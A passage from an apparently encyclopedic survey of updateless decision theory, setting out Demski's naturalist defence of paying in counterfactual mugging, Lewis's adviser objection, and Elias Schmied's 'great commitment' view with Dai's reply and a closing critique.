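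Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two conditions may be equally general. He also acknowledges the drawback that UDT needs a prior, which the situation doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. No single updateless procedure is best for every problem.

Someone who thinks like an adviser can resist the whole approach. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, argued that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. An adviser can't tell such people that their problem is badly designed. Even if an agent's beliefs are calibrated, the fact that a designer would build an agent to pay doesn't yet show that an agent nobody designed should pay.

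Demski, taking the naturalist's point of view, argues that an agent consists of many decisions that serve common purposes, much as an animal's parts work together to keep it alive. Advice that makes some of these decisions work against others would not serve those purposes. This is the strongest reply to time-slice rationality because it gives the agent a reason to treat its earlier self as more than a stranger. But it applies only to the extent that the purposes are shared. Demski allows an agent to refuse Omega if the coin's result is part of what the agent is uncertain about valuing. His argument counts against updating automatically, but it does not show that every agent must pay.

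### Paying as a matter of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (8 July 2026), Elias Schmied proposes another way to reconcile the two sides. He suggests treating FDT and UDT as theories of which commitments it would have been good to make, and CDT and EDT as theories of which acts are rational. A person can then make what he calls the great commitment, a resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

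Unlike a contract, the great commitment also covers offers nobody foresaw. Someone who made it last year, before hearing of Omega, should pay if they meet Omega today. Schmied describes the motive as loyalty to one's past self. He applies it to a version of Bomb in which the alternative to burning is a glitter bomb and hours of cleaning. His imagined agent weeps and reaches for the glitter, but finally takes the box with the live bomb because it can't bring itself to betray its earlier self. Schmied thinks it is an empirical question whether a real person could do this.

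Schmied prefers this account to Global CDT because it replaces many separate assessments of rules and characters with one idea. It also avoids some of the problems with agents that rewrite themselves. A CDT agent that makes the great commitment still has reason to exclude predictions made before the commitment. But Schmied argues that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them in enough detail.

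Dai objected that the proposal gives up too much. He would rather find an account of rationality on which people should simply do what is rational than concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments. A commenter on Schmied's site compared the situation to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, where the best rule can require an act that isn't best. Schmied disagreed. He said that supporters of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the apparently irrational act is correct, and that he thinks they are right. In his sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he starts with commitment theory, then defends the metaphysical assumptions he thinks the full view requires.

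The great commitment gives an agent a reason to pay only if the agent has already made it. If the agent in Nesov's story first considers it after the coin lands tails, both CDT and EDT will value a commitment that covers the present offer at −$100. Arguing that the agent should pay anyway, because committing earlier would have been good, assumes the updateless rule that the commitment was meant to justify.
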